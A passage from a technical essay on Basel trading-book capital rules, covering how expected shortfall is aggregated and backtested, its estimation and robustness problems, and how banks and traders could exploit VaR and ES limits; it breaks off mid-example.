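$$\mathrm{IMCC} = 0.5\,\mathrm{ES}_{all} + 0.5\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ES}_i$$

IMCC is the internally modelled capital charge, ES_all is the ES of the whole portfolio, and ES_i is the ES when only class *i* can move, each after the adjustments for liquidity and stress. The Committee considered prescribing correlations between the classes but chose averaging as a simpler method. Averaging is still not very simple in practice, because a bank may need up to 63 separate ES figures a day, though the Committee allows weekly updates of some of them.

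Only risk factors with enough real prices enter these formulas. A real price comes from the bank's own trades, from trades between independent parties or from a firm quote. A factor needs either at least 24 such prices a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or at least 100 a year. The rest are non-modellable risk factors. For each one, the bank estimates the loss in a stress scenario at least as severe as a 97.5% ES in a bad period, over a horizon of at least 20 days. If the supervisor rejects the scenario, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss.

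If *s*ₖ is the stress loss for factor *k*, the total for most of these factors is

$$\mathrm{SES} = \sqrt{\left(0.6\sum_k s_k\right)^2 + (1-0.6^2)\sum_k s_k^2}$$

This is the standard deviation formula for a sum of variables with a correlation of 0.36 between each pair. For risks specific to one company's shares or bonds, a bank can use a more lenient correlation of zero if it shows that this is appropriate. The 2016 version allowed almost no diversification here. By 2019 the Basel Committee had found that the effect on capital was much greater than it first estimated, and some factors that seemed suitable for modelling had failed the test.

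Under the current rules, a risk factor with too little data is taken out of the model, and this charge usually raises the capital required for it. In the earlier example of commercial mortgage securities, a lack of data from bad periods had the opposite effect and made the measured risk low. The test counts prices, though, so an instrument that trades every day through four calm years passes it easily. Only the stressed calibration addresses that problem, and only if the next period of stress resembles the one chosen from 2007 or later.

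### A worked case

Suppose a bank holds shares in large companies, with a horizon of 10 days, and bonds of lower-rated companies, whose credit spreads have a horizon of 60 days. The bank has hedged the bonds' interest rate risk. In the worst 12 months since 2007, the 10-day expected shortfall on the reduced set of factors is 10 for the whole portfolio, 8 for the shares alone and 5 for the credit spreads alone.

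After day ten, only the credit spreads still add risk, over further stages of 10, 20 and 20 days. The liquidity-adjusted ES of the whole portfolio is therefore √(10² + 5² × 1 + 5² × 2 + 5² × 2) = √225 = 15. It remains 8 for the shares alone and is 5 × √6 = 12.2 for the credit spreads alone.

On the same basis, the ES for the past twelve months is 9 with the full set of factors and 7.5 with the reduced set. The reduced set gives 83% of the full figure, which passes the 75% test, and the scaling ratio is 1.2. We assume the ratio is the same for each class.

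| | Whole portfolio | Shares alone | Credit spreads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day ES, stressed period, reduced set | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| After the liquidity horizons | 15 | 8 | 12.2 |
| After scaling up by 1.2 | 18 | 9.6 | 14.7 |

The two classes add up to 24.3, and averaging that with 18 gives an IMCC of 21.1. The bank also has two non-modellable factors with stress losses of 3 and 4. Their total is √((0.6 × 7)² + 0.64 × 25) = 5.8, which is between the simple sum of 7 and the 5 that independent losses would give.

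The requirement is the higher of the latest total and an average over the past 60 days in which the modelled part counts one and a half times:

$$C = \max\{\mathrm{IMCC}_{t-1} + \mathrm{SES}_{t-1},\; 1.5\,\mathrm{IMCC}_{avg} + \mathrm{SES}_{avg}\}$$

If nothing has changed in 60 days, the charge comes to 1.5 × 21.1 + 5.8 = 37.5, which adds 469 to risk-weighted assets. The multiplier of 1.5 can rise to 2 if the model fails tests against actual results. The bank must also add a separate charge for defaults over a one-year period.

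Of the 37.5, 10 comes from the original ten-day ES and 27.5 from the adjustments. If losses were close to normal, using a 99% VaR instead of the 97.5% ES throughout would barely change the total.

### Estimation error

In a 250-day year, the 97.5% expected shortfall averages about the six worst daily losses, while only two or three days fall in the worst 1%. But that average includes the largest losses, which vary most from one sample to another.

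Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk*, found that ES needs a larger sample than VaR to reach the same accuracy. They repeated this finding in *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* (2005) and argued for ES by showing how VaR can mislead a bank that has a concentrated loan portfolio or holds currencies under stress.

Danielsson and Zhou work out how much larger the sample must be when a bank uses historical simulation. If *k* is the number of observations in the tail and *a* the tail index, the standard errors, as fractions of the true values, are approximately

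$$\mathrm{VaR}:\ \frac{1}{a\sqrt{k}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ES}:\ \frac{1}{a\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{2(a-1)}{a-2}}$$

At the same confidence level and with a tail index of 3, the variance of the ES estimate is four times that of the VaR estimate, so a bank would need four times as much data to make ES as precise. The Committee's choice of 97.5% for ES reduces this ratio to 1.6, because *k*, the number of losses in the tail, is two and a half times as large as at 99%. ES at 97.5% and VaR at 99% are equally precise when the index is 6, and ES is more precise only for thinner tails. Since market losses commonly have an index below 5, the Committee's expectation that ES would be more stable looks wrong for banks that estimate their risk this way, though a model that fits a smooth curve to the data may behave differently.

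With one year of data and an index of 3, the formulas give a standard error of 21% for the 99% VaR and 27% for the 97.5% ES. Both figures are too low because the formulas describe large samples. In simulations, Danielsson and Zhou found that the formulas become accurate only with about fifty years of daily data. In small samples, the errors are lopsided, and the upper end of a 99% confidence interval is a multiple of the estimate.

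The ten-day price changes pose a further problem because a bank may take them from overlapping periods, such as days 1 to 10 and days 2 to 11. A year contains roughly 250 of these periods but only 25 that do not overlap, so one bad week can supply all six observations in the tail. Danielsson and Zhou prove that using overlapping ten-day data multiplies the variance of either estimate by ten for a given *k*. They recommend scaling up one-day figures instead. The current standard does not allow this for the first ten days, but it relies on scaling for longer periods.

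The paper concludes that VaR is preferable unless there is a specific reason to use ES. The incentive to take tail risk seems a good enough reason, because the difference between 21% and 27% is small compared with the losses that VaR can miss. The paper also finds that either estimate can be close to noise with the samples banks typically use, which is more troubling for the rules.

The Basel Committee accepted the argument about estimation error in one place, the separate default charge. It wanted a 99.9% confidence level over one year, to match the banking book, but worried that an ES at that level "might be too unstable" and chose VaR. Under the standard, banks therefore still measure the rarest credit losses in the trading book with a statistic that does not reflect how far those losses exceed the threshold.

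### Robustness

A related objection is that a single observation can change ES a great deal. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) examined how much an estimate moves when one data point is added to the sample, and found that ES estimated from historical data was less robust than historical VaR. For instance, suppose a bank's six worst losses in a year are 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. If ES is estimated as their average and VaR as the third largest, ES is 12.5 and VaR is 13. If the worst loss is 75 instead of 15, ES rises to 22.5 and VaR is still 13. The paper also found a general conflict between this kind of robustness and subadditivity, so a regulator who wants a measure that always rewards diversification has to accept some sensitivity to extreme data.

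Kou and Peng (2014) conclude in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* that regulators should use median shortfall, the median of the losses in the tail instead of their mean. They also point out that ES can miss an enormous loss if its probability is small enough. A hypothetical portfolio C that loses 10 on 24 of 1,000 days and 960 on one has a 97.5% ES of 48, the same as portfolio B, whose worst loss is 200. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects ES to reveal the worst case. But median shortfall is VaR at a higher level (98.75% if the tail is the worst 2.5%), and it is 10 for portfolios A, B and C.

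Emmer and colleagues reply that in finance and insurance, very large losses are real, not measurement errors. Insurers may even record large claims more accurately than small ones. On this view, a regulator should want the jump from 12.5 to 22.5, since the bank really did lose 75. A risk measure should withstand small errors in the data, and ES does. If each loss is off by 0.1 on average, the 97.5% ES can be off by at most 4, because it averages the worst fortieth of the distribution.

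VaR can fail this test when there is a gap between possible losses. For example, suppose a loan costs the bank 100 if the borrower defaults. If the estimated probability of default rises from 0.99% to 1.01%, the 99% VaR jumps from zero to 100, while the 97.5% ES rises from 39.6 to 40.4. Banks also take the risk measure into account when they choose their portfolios. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* finds, in several simple problems of this kind, that minimizing VaR generally leads to choices that are not robust, while minimizing ES generally leads to robust ones.

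Emmer and colleagues add that ES estimates often use more data than VaR estimates. In a simulation of 100,000 outcomes, the 99% ES averages 1,000 of them, while the VaR depends on a few near a single point. This reply is weaker, because using more simulated outcomes reduces the noise of the simulation but not the errors in the underlying model, which is still based on a few years of prices.

### Evidence and continuity

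The crisis provided evidence for the direction of most of these changes but much less for the exact numbers. In 2013 the Committee explained in detail why estimates of diversification were unreliable, but did not specify how much weight to give the bank's own model. It later set the weight at one half, as a compromise between trusting the model's correlations and ignoring them.

Regulators chose the confidence level for continuity with the old rule, but they did not choose the multiplier that way. Basel 2.5 required at least three times VaR plus three times stressed VaR, while the new standard requires one and a half times a stressed ES. For a bank with one class of risk, a single liquidity horizon and roughly normal losses, a 40-day horizon doubles the ten-day figure, which makes the new charge about equal to the stressed VaR part of the old one. With any shorter horizon, the new charge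 is lower. If the bank in the worked case had a ten-day VaR of 12 in the stressed period and 6 in the current one, it would have needed about 54 under Basel 2.5, compared with 37.5 now. Both figures exclude default charges.

The package still raised requirements. Using data from 37 banks at the end of 2017, the Basel Committee estimated that market risk would make up 7.2% of risk-weighted assets under the 2016 version, compared with 4.4% under Basel 2.5. The 2019 revision brought the estimate down to 5.3%. Among other changes, the Committee cut the standardised risk weights by 30% for interest rates and 50% for currencies. It said this would keep the overall level broadly consistent with its original expectation, so it adjusted the weights partly to reach a total. That total was uncertain because banks had not yet built the systems to compute it. For non-modellable risk factors, the Committee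 replaced each bank's figure with the sample median, then reduced it by 60% to allow for the revision.

The 97.5% level depends even more on the 1996 rule. If that rule had used a 95% VaR, matching it under a normal distribution would have given an ES level of about 87.5%, even though the evidence about tail losses would have been the same.

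## Checking expected shortfall against actual losses

A capital requirement based on a bank's own model is only as reliable as that model, so supervisors backtest the model by comparing its past forecasts with the losses that followed. Backtesting is easy for VaR but awkward for ES. When the Basel Committee switched the capital calculation to ES, it kept VaR for backtesting, which critics took as a sign that ES was flawed.

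### Counting exceptions

If a bank's 99% VaR is right, the next day's loss has a 1% probability of exceeding it. A day when this happens is called an exception. For VaR forecasts to be valid, Emmer and colleagues require exceptions to occur at the stated rate and independently of one another. The number of exceptions in 250 trading days then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 2.5. This is true whatever the bank holds and however fat the tail of its losses, so a supervisor needs only each day's forecast and result.

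ES has no equivalent test, because the number of days on which losses should exceed it depends on the shape of the tail. Losses exceed a correct 97.5% ES on 0.97% of days if they are normally distributed and on 0.75% if they follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Portfolio B, which loses 10 on 20 days in 1,000 and 200 on five, exceeds its ES on 0.5% of days. A supervisor would need to know the distribution that the test is supposed to check in order to know how many days to expect.

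### Elicitability

Another way to check forecasts is to score them. A scoring function *S*(*x*, *y*) sets a penalty for forecasting *x* when the outcome is *y*, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins. A statistic is elicitable if some scoring function makes its true value the one forecast with the lowest expected penalty, so that a forecaster does best by being honest. The squared error does this for the mean and the absolute error for the median. For VaR at level α, a suitable function is

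$$S(x,y) = \left(\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\} - \alpha\right)(x-y)$$

where the term in bold is 1 if the loss *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. At the 99% level, a forecast that turns out too high costs 0.01 for each unit of the gap, and one that turns out too low costs 0.99. If the forecaster raises *x* slightly, the expected penalty changes at the rate P(*L* ≤ *x*) − α. This is negative below the 99% quantile and positive above it, so the expected penalty is lowest at the VaR.

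*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), which appeared in a statistics journal in 2011, showed that ES has no such function. Suppose a bank faces either a certain loss of 48 or the losses of portfolio B. The 97.5% ES is 48 in both cases, so a scoring function that worked for ES would give 48 the lowest expected penalty in both. If a fair coin decides which case the bank faces, the expected penalty for any forecast is the average of its expected penalties in the two cases, so 48 is still the best forecast. But the ES is now 63.2, because the worst 2.5% of outcomes consist of a 0.25% chance of losing 200 and a 2.25% chance of losing 48. A scoring function that works for each case separately therefore fails when the coin decides between them.

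VaR does not have this problem, because two distributions with the same 99% quantile still have that quantile after mixing.

### Testing one model or ranking several

Acerbi and Szekely (2014) argued in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* that ES can be backtested, and that the many people who had concluded otherwise were confusing two tasks. A scoring function helps a bank choose between several models of the same losses. A supervisor has to decide whether a single bank's model is acceptable, and the function's average penalty does not settle that because it has no natural pass mark. Supervisors had never used VaR's scoring function in their backtests either, and had counted exceptions instead.

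Acerbi and Szekely proposed three tests of ES. The simplest to run adds up the losses on days when the loss exceeds the 97.5% VaR, each divided by that day's ES forecast:

$$Z = 1 - \frac{1}{250 \times 0.025}\sum_{\text{exceptions}} \frac{L_t}{\mathrm{ES}_t}$$

If the model is right, *Z* is zero on average, and a negative value suggests that the bank has understated its risk. In simulations with a range of Student t distributions, *Z* for an accurate model fell below −0.7 about 5% of the time and below −1.8 about 0.01% of the time, except when tails were very fat. Supervisors could therefore use these two values as fixed warning levels.

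Suppose a bank holds portfolio B but reports an ES of 10 instead of 48 because it believes it holds portfolio A, which never loses more than 10. In one year it loses 10 on five days and 200 on one. Divided by the reported ES, these losses sum to 5 + 20 = 25, so *Z* is 1 − 25/6.25 = −3, far below the lower warning level. The 99% VaR is 10 for both portfolios, so the bank has only one exception by the usual count, fewer than the expected 2.5.

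When only the tail of the model was wrong, the *Z* test did only slightly better than counting exceptions. Acerbi and Szekely simulated a model that assumed a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom when the true one had three, and shifted the losses so that the 97.5% VaR stayed correct. With a false alarm rate of about 4%, counting 99% exceptions detected the error in 25% of simulated years and the *Z* test in 29%. Another of their tests, which measures only the average size of the exceptions, detected it in 73%, but it needs more data because the supervisor must have the model's forecast of the whole tail for every day to work out the pass mark. The *Z* test had a clearer advantage over counting when losses of every size were 22% larger than the model assumed (52% against 37%).

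Kou and Peng object that tests of this kind check the model's distribution of losses in the tail, so a failure does not prove that the ES figure itself is wrong. That is true, but it is still useful for a supervisor to know that a bank's model gets the tail wrong. Dimitriadis and Bayer (2019), in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, make the more practical objection that most of the tests need information banks do not have to report. Their own test needs only the ES forecasts and the actual results. It estimates the true ES as a linear function of the forecast and checks whether the intercept is zero and the slope is one.

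Moldenhauer and Pitera (2018), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, propose a backtest almost as simple as counting exceptions. They add each day's ES forecast to that day's profit or loss, rank the results from worst to best, and find the largest number of worst days that still add up to a negative total. With a correct 97.5% ES and a smooth distribution, the count should be about six in 250 days. For the bank that reported an ES of 10, the worst day comes to −190, the next five come to zero and all the others to +10, so the count is 24.

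Whether ES is "backtestable" thus depends partly on the definition. *General properties of backtestable statistics* (Acerbi and Szekely, 2017) proposed a strict definition that allows a test to use only the statistic and the outcome, and ES does not meet it. The tests above all avoid this problem by also using VaR, the rest of the tail or further assumptions.

### Scoring both measures together

ES can have a scoring function if the forecaster reports VaR as well, as Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved under mild conditions. Once the VaR is known, ES is just the mean of the losses beyond it, and means are elicitable. Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, give a general formula for these joint scoring functions. For a VaR forecast *v* and a positive ES forecast *e*, one simple case is

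$$S(v,e,L) = \frac{1}{e}\left(v + \frac{\max(L-v,\,0)}{1-\alpha}\right) + \ln e$$

The expected value of the bracket is lowest when *v* is the true VaR, where it equals the true ES. The expected penalty is then ES/*e* + ln *e*, which is lowest when *e* equals the true ES. A forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by reporting honest estimates of both VaR and ES.

Kou and Peng constructed a case in which a joint score produces a bad result. The bank reports the correct VaR but understates its ES, while the regulator's benchmark model understates VaR by the same proportion but has the correct ES. Under their scoring function, the bank scored better than the benchmark even when it understated ES by almost 45%. They also found that for a bank 15 times as large, the score hardly changed with the ES forecast.

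These results depend heavily on the choice of scoring function. With the logarithmic function above and an understatement of 45%, the bank's expected penalty is 1.22 and the benchmark's is 1.07, leaving out a constant, so the benchmark ranks higher. Multiplying all losses and forecasts by 15 adds the same amount to every model's penalty, so the ranking doesn't change. But Kou and Peng's general point still holds, because a joint score ranks pairs of forecasts, and a good VaR forecast can make up for a poor ES forecast.

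Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) proposed in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* that supervisors use such scores to compare each bank's model with a standard one. In their simulation, the average return changed from day to day. One model used each day's average, while a cruder one used only the overall distribution of returns. When the bank had the cruder model and the standard model was the better one, the bank's model still passed ordinary backtests because it had about the right number of exceptions over the year. Comparing the two models' scores showed that a better model was available.

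A supervisor could also require the bank to show that its model beats a benchmark, as a drug company must show that a new medicine works. Under ordinary backtesting, the bank keeps its model unless the evidence against it is strong, and Nolde and Ziegel stress that passing such a test does not show that a model is right. This would need a benchmark that forecasts VaR and ES every day, but the standardised approach, the obvious candidate, produces a capital charge instead.

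### Replacing expected shortfall with quantiles

Since ES is an average of VaRs at higher and higher levels, a supervisor could test several of those VaRs by counting exceptions. Emmer and colleagues suggest four. For a 97.5% ES, the approximation is

$$\mathrm{ES}_{97.5\%} \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mathrm{VaR}_{97.5\%} + \mathrm{VaR}_{98.125\%} + \mathrm{VaR}_{98.75\%} + \mathrm{VaR}_{99.375\%}\right)$$

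The ES estimate counts as reliable if all four VaR forecasts pass and someone also inspects the largest losses by hand. The inspection is essential because the four exception counts don't depend on how far a loss goes beyond the highest quantile. Averaging the four VaRs gives 2.19 for a standard normal distribution, close to the ES of 2.34, but 4.08 for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose ES is 5.04. For portfolio B, the four VaRs are 0, 10, 10 and 10, so their average is 7.5, while the ES is 48. Adding more quantiles would narrow the gap but weaken the test, because each new level has fewer exceptions to count. Emmer and colleagues accept that checking ES with the same certainty as VaR takes a much longer sample.

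Kou and Peng prefer median shortfall to ES partly because it is elicitable. They prove that quantiles and the mean are the only elicitable measures that satisfy a set of five axioms from decision theory. Median shortfall qualifies because it is a quantile. Half of the worst 2.5% of cases is 1.25%, which is why the median of that tail is the 98.75% VaR. In general,

$$\mathrm{MS}_{\alpha} = \mathrm{VaR}_{(1+\alpha)/2}$$

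A supervisor could backtest median shortfall by counting exceptions and would expect about three a year. But adopting it would only have lowered the old VaR rule from 99% to 98.75%, and Kou and Peng concede that median shortfall does not measure the risk beyond that point.

They also favour median shortfall because it depends less on the choice of model. For a portfolio of American shares worth $1 million, replacing a normal distribution with a Student t raised the one-day 97.5% ES by 10%, from $20,586 to $22,690, and median shortfall by 6%. But those models differ mainly in how fat their tails are, and the Committee wanted a measure that responds to that.

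Expectiles, which generalize the mean, are both coherent and elicitable. Emmer and colleagues considered them as a replacement for ES but found them less intuitive and liable to miss some concentrations of risk.

### The tests in the Basel standard

The Basel Committee adopted none of the ES tests. Its current standard backtests a bank's overall model by comparing a one-day 99% VaR with the results of the past 250 trading days. The Committee uses a one-day horizon because a bank's positions change so much over longer periods that the eventual profit or loss is a poor test of the original forecast.

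The bank must calculate each day's result in two ways. The actual result includes trades made during the day but leaves out fees and commissions, because steady fee income could hide a faulty model. For the hypothetical result, the bank revalues the previous evening's positions at the new prices, as though it had made no trades since. The bank counts exceptions separately for each result, and the higher count applies. A day with a missing forecast or result also counts as an exception. A bank may ask to disregard an exception if a non-modellable risk factor caused it and the capital for that factor exceeds the day's loss.

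With up to four exceptions, the model is in the green zone and the capital multiplier normally stays at 1.5. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone, where the multiplier rises in steps to 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and 1.92. With ten or more, the model is in the red zone, and the supervisor raises the multiplier to 2 or withdraws permission for the model.

Each trading desk must also pass its own tests. The bank counts the desk's exceptions at 99% and 97.5%, a variant of the quantile method with two levels instead of four. If the desk has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% within twelve months, it must use the standardised approach. An accurate model would average 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions, so these limits are very loose. The standard allows supervisors to let desks keep using their models when extreme market stress causes exceptions at many banks at once, as happened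 in March 2020.

The profit-and-loss attribution test checks whether the risk model values the desk's positions in the same way as the systems that produce its reported results. For each of the past 250 days, the bank compares the hypothetical result with the profit or loss that the risk model calculates from that day's market moves. It then computes the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the days rank in the two series, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

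| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk may use its model |
| Amber | Any other combination | | The desk may use its model but pays a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk must use the standardised approach |

The attribution test can reveal missing risk factors and crude pricing shortcuts. It does not check the probabilities the model assigns to large market moves, since both profit-and-loss series it compares are calculated from the moves that actually happened.

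### What 250 days can reveal

If the true probability of an exception is *p* and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

$$P(N=k) = \binom{250}{k}p^k(1-p)^{250-k}$$

For an accurate 99% model, *p* is 1%. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone. If the true rate is 2%, the same five chances are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%. These add up to 43.9%, so a model with twice the claimed rate of exceptions stays in the green zone in more than two years out of five.

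| True exception rate | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee itself published these probabilities. It chose three zones because it concluded that no single cut-off could both pass accurate models and flag inaccurate ones. The limits for trading desks are weaker still. A desk whose true exception rate at the 99% level is 5% has a 52% chance of staying within the limit of 12.

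The steps in the multiplier are meant to restore roughly the capital that an accurate model would have required. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's VaR is really a 98% VaR. If losses are normally distributed, the 99% quantile is about 13% higher than the 98% quantile, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.70. If losses follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the gap is 30%. The Committee acknowledges that fat tails may call for larger increases and says that it took them into account when it set the steps.

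A longer record would help. Under the Committee's method for setting the zones, the amber zone for 1,000 days would begin at 15 exceptions, and a model with a true exception rate of 2% would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But that record takes four years to collect, and the bank is likely to change both its portfolio and its model in that time. No such record exists for estimates of catastrophes. The calculation also assumes that exceptions are independent, but they tend to cluster when markets become volatile, so a bank can look accurate for several calm years and then have ten exceptions in a month. The zones depend only on the total number of exceptions, and Acerbi and Szekely report that the industry usually checks for clusters by looking at a chart.

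### The size of the largest losses

Regulators moved to ES because VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond the quantile, but the backtests do not measure it either. A bank that loses 11 when its VaR is 10 has one exception, and so does a bank with the same VaR that loses 200. Banks must document and explain each exception, so the supervisor will hear about the loss of 200, but the multiplier depends only on the number of exceptions.

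The bank that mistakes portfolio B for portfolio A has a 99% chance of staying in the green zone, because its 99% VaR of 10 is correct and its losses exceed that figure on only 0.5% of days. Yet it reports an ES of 10 instead of 48 and holds about a fifth of the capital that the rule intends. Testing desks at a second quantile, 97.5%, does not catch the error, because the bank's VaR is correct there too.

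The attribution test does not fill the gap either. Suppose a risk model puts the loss on the worst day of the year at 20 when the true figure is 200. If that day is still the worst in both series, the error does not affect the Spearman correlation. A single day can move the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by at most 1/250, or 0.004, compared with a threshold of 0.09.

Adding one of the proposed ES tests would help only in years when a large loss occurs, and portfolio B has none in 29% of years. The ES that sets capital is also calibrated to a period of stress, and results from an ordinary year can't confirm a forecast about a crisis. Even a perfect one-day ES backtest would therefore check only the unstressed version of the model. For the stressed figure, the supervisor has to rely on judgement about the choice of period, the data and the scaling.

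## How each limit can be gamed in theory

Suppose a bank sells an insurance contract that loses 1,000 with probability 0.9% and otherwise earns 10. The 99% VaR shows no loss, even if the bank sells a hundred of these contracts on the same event. The worst 2.5% of cases consist of a 0.9% chance of losing 1,000 and a 1.6% chance of earning 10, so the 97.5% ES is a loss of 354. This figure grows with every such contract the bank sells.

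ES therefore limits how much of this insurance a bank can sell, but because of the gap Kou and Peng pointed out, the bank can still move to a rarer and larger loss. A contract that loses 10,000 with probability 0.09% also has an ES of about 360.

Shareholders may prefer the rarer loss because limited liability caps their losses at what they invested. Suppose that for either contract, shareholders put up capital of 360, buyers pay 10, and creditors or the government bear any loss beyond the capital. With the 1,000 contract, the shareholders' expected loss is 0.9% of 360, or 3.2, and the expected loss to creditors or the government is 5.8. With the 10,000 contract, the shareholders' expected loss falls to 0.3 and the expected loss to creditors or the government rises to 8.7.

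A bank can game a limit by taking risks that the measure misses, as in this example. It can also choose a model that gives a lower risk estimate for the same positions, or move activity outside the rule's scope. Most of the mathematical results concern the first method.

### An investor under a VaR limit

A VaR limit can distort choices even when nobody sets out to exploit it. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies a risk-averse investor who must have, say, a 99% chance of ending a fixed period with wealth above some floor. The paper assumes a complete market, in which the investor can buy or sell a payoff in any possible future state of the economy, and takes prices as given.

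A payoff in a bad state costs more, per unit of probability, than a payoff in a good one, because people value money most when the economy is doing badly. The limit allows the investor to finish below the floor in 1% of cases, so the cheapest strategy is to leave the worst 1% of states uninsured. In moderately bad states, the investor buys just enough protection to finish at the floor. Paying for that protection leaves less wealth in all the other states, including the worst ones, so the largest losses are larger than they would be without the limit. The strategy amounts to insuring the whole portfolio and then selling options that pay out only in the worst states, much like the bank's insurance contract.

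In Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, the harm is small. In one, an investor starts with 1, has a floor of 0.9 after a year and values every doubling of wealth equally. The VaR limit cuts the chance of finishing below the floor from 28% to 1%. In the worst 1% of states, wealth is about 11% lower than it would be without the limit, at most 0.40 instead of 0.45. But the present value of all shortfalls below the floor drops from 8.6% of starting wealth to 1.4%. Across the cases they tabulate, losses in the worst states are 1% to 10% larger than the unconstrained investor's.

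They propose limiting the expected loss instead:

$$E\left[\xi\,\max(F-W,\,0)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here *W* is final wealth, *F* is the floor, and ξ is the price today of one unit of money in a given state, divided by the state's probability. The left side is the cost of insuring against every shortfall below the floor. Under this limit, the investor still finishes below the floor in the worst states but partly insures against them, and loses less there than with no limit. Worst-state losses under the VaR limit were often two to ten times those under the expected-loss limit, though the ratio depends on how tightly a regulator sets each limit.

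This is evidence for limiting the size of losses, but not directly for ES, which uses actual probabilities instead of market prices. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) also found that the problem is smaller when prices can jump, because an investor with a VaR limit then moves towards insuring the whole portfolio.

The effect on the wider market is less clear. Basak and Shapiro found that investors with VaR limits make a falling market more volatile, because those close to the threshold buy more shares, hoping to finish at the floor. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, uses a related model and finds that such investors tend to reduce volatility, though with an undesirable effect in some cases.

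### Surpluses that hide defaults

ES has a weakness of its own when a regulator uses it to decide whether a bank has enough capital. A bank's capital covers its 97.5% ES exactly when its assets minus its debts, averaged over the worst 2.5% of cases, are at least zero. That average can include cases in which the bank is solvent, as in these two examples:

| | Bank P | Bank Q |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% of cases | Debts exceed assets by 30 | Debts exceed assets by 60 |
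| Next 1.5% of cases | Surplus of 10 | Surplus of 40 |
| All other cases | Surplus of 40 or more | Surplus of 40 or more |
| Average over the worst 2.5% | −6 | 0 |
| 97.5% ES test | Fails | Passes |
| 99% VaR test | Passes | Passes |

Bank Q defaults as often as Bank P and costs its creditors twice as much, yet only Bank Q passes the ES test. In the test, Bank Q's larger surplus in the next 1.5% of cases offsets its larger default, but that surplus goes to shareholders and doesn't reduce the creditors' losses. A bank can therefore pass the test by taking a position that makes its defaults worse.

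Koch-Medina and Munari (2016), in *Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall*, conclude that ES rules can give a misleading picture of the tail and do not necessarily protect creditors much better than VaR rules. They also found that a bank's wish to protect its franchise value, meaning the future profits it would lose if it failed, may not be enough to hold it back. This deterrent weakens as failure becomes less likely. In the insurance example, a bank with a franchise worth 1,000 expects to lose 9 of it if its probability of failure is 0.9%, but only 0.9 if the probability is 0.09%. Koch-Medina and Munari do not reject ES as a risk measure and ask only for caution in using it to set capital.

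One remedy is to count every surplus as zero before taking the average. Bank P then has an expected tail loss of 12 and Bank Q of 24, so P would meet a cap of 15 and Q would exceed it. *Diversification, protection of liability holders and regulatory arbitrage* (Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić, 2015) analysed tests of this kind, which ignore the owners' surplus. It also considered a cap on the average of some convex function of the default, such as its square. Using the square would make Bank Q look four times as bad as Bank P.

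Under a coherent measure, a bank that passes the test would also pass if all its positions were twice as large. Koch-Medina and colleagues prove that a test that has this scaling property, ignores surpluses and rewards diversification must forbid any default in certain scenarios and disregard the others. A regulator who wants to tolerate small defaults but not large ones therefore has to give up the scaling property. The cap of 15 lacks this property, because a bank with twice Bank P's positions would have an expected tail loss of 24 and fail. Koch-Medina and colleagues also acknowledge that their one-period model leaves out any benefit that a surplus may bring to creditors or society.

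### A trader with limited liability

*Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) gives the broadest result against ES. It models a trader who cares less about each further unit of loss, so that losing two million is less than twice as bad as losing one million. Psychologists have observed such preferences, but they can also be rational. A trader who ruins a bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, however large the loss, and a company with limited liability is in a similar position.

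Armstrong and Brigo also assume a complete market and a limit that applies once over a fixed period. They further assume that the price of protection, relative to the probability of a payout, rises without bound as the insured states get worse. This last assumption holds in the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option prices, whenever shares have a different expected return from safe bonds. Under these assumptions, they prove that neither a VaR limit nor an ES limit lowers the expected utility the trader can reach.

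The proof uses a simple trade. The trader receives a gain *g* in all cases except the worst share α, in which the loss is *b*. If the limit on ES is *l* and the tail is the worst share *p*, the trader just meets the limit by setting

$$b = \frac{p\,l + (p-\alpha)\,g}{\alpha}$$

As α shrinks, *b* grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, so the expected loss α*b* barely changes. But buyers pay more and more for each unit of expected payout, so the income from selling this protection is eventually enough to fund any gain *g*. Meanwhile, the trader's dislike of the loss, weighted by the loss's probability, approaches zero.

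To see how quickly this happens, take a Black–Scholes market with a one-year horizon, an interest rate of zero and an expected return on shares of 0.4 standard deviations a year. A trader with no money to invest and an ES limit of 100 can choose any of these trades:

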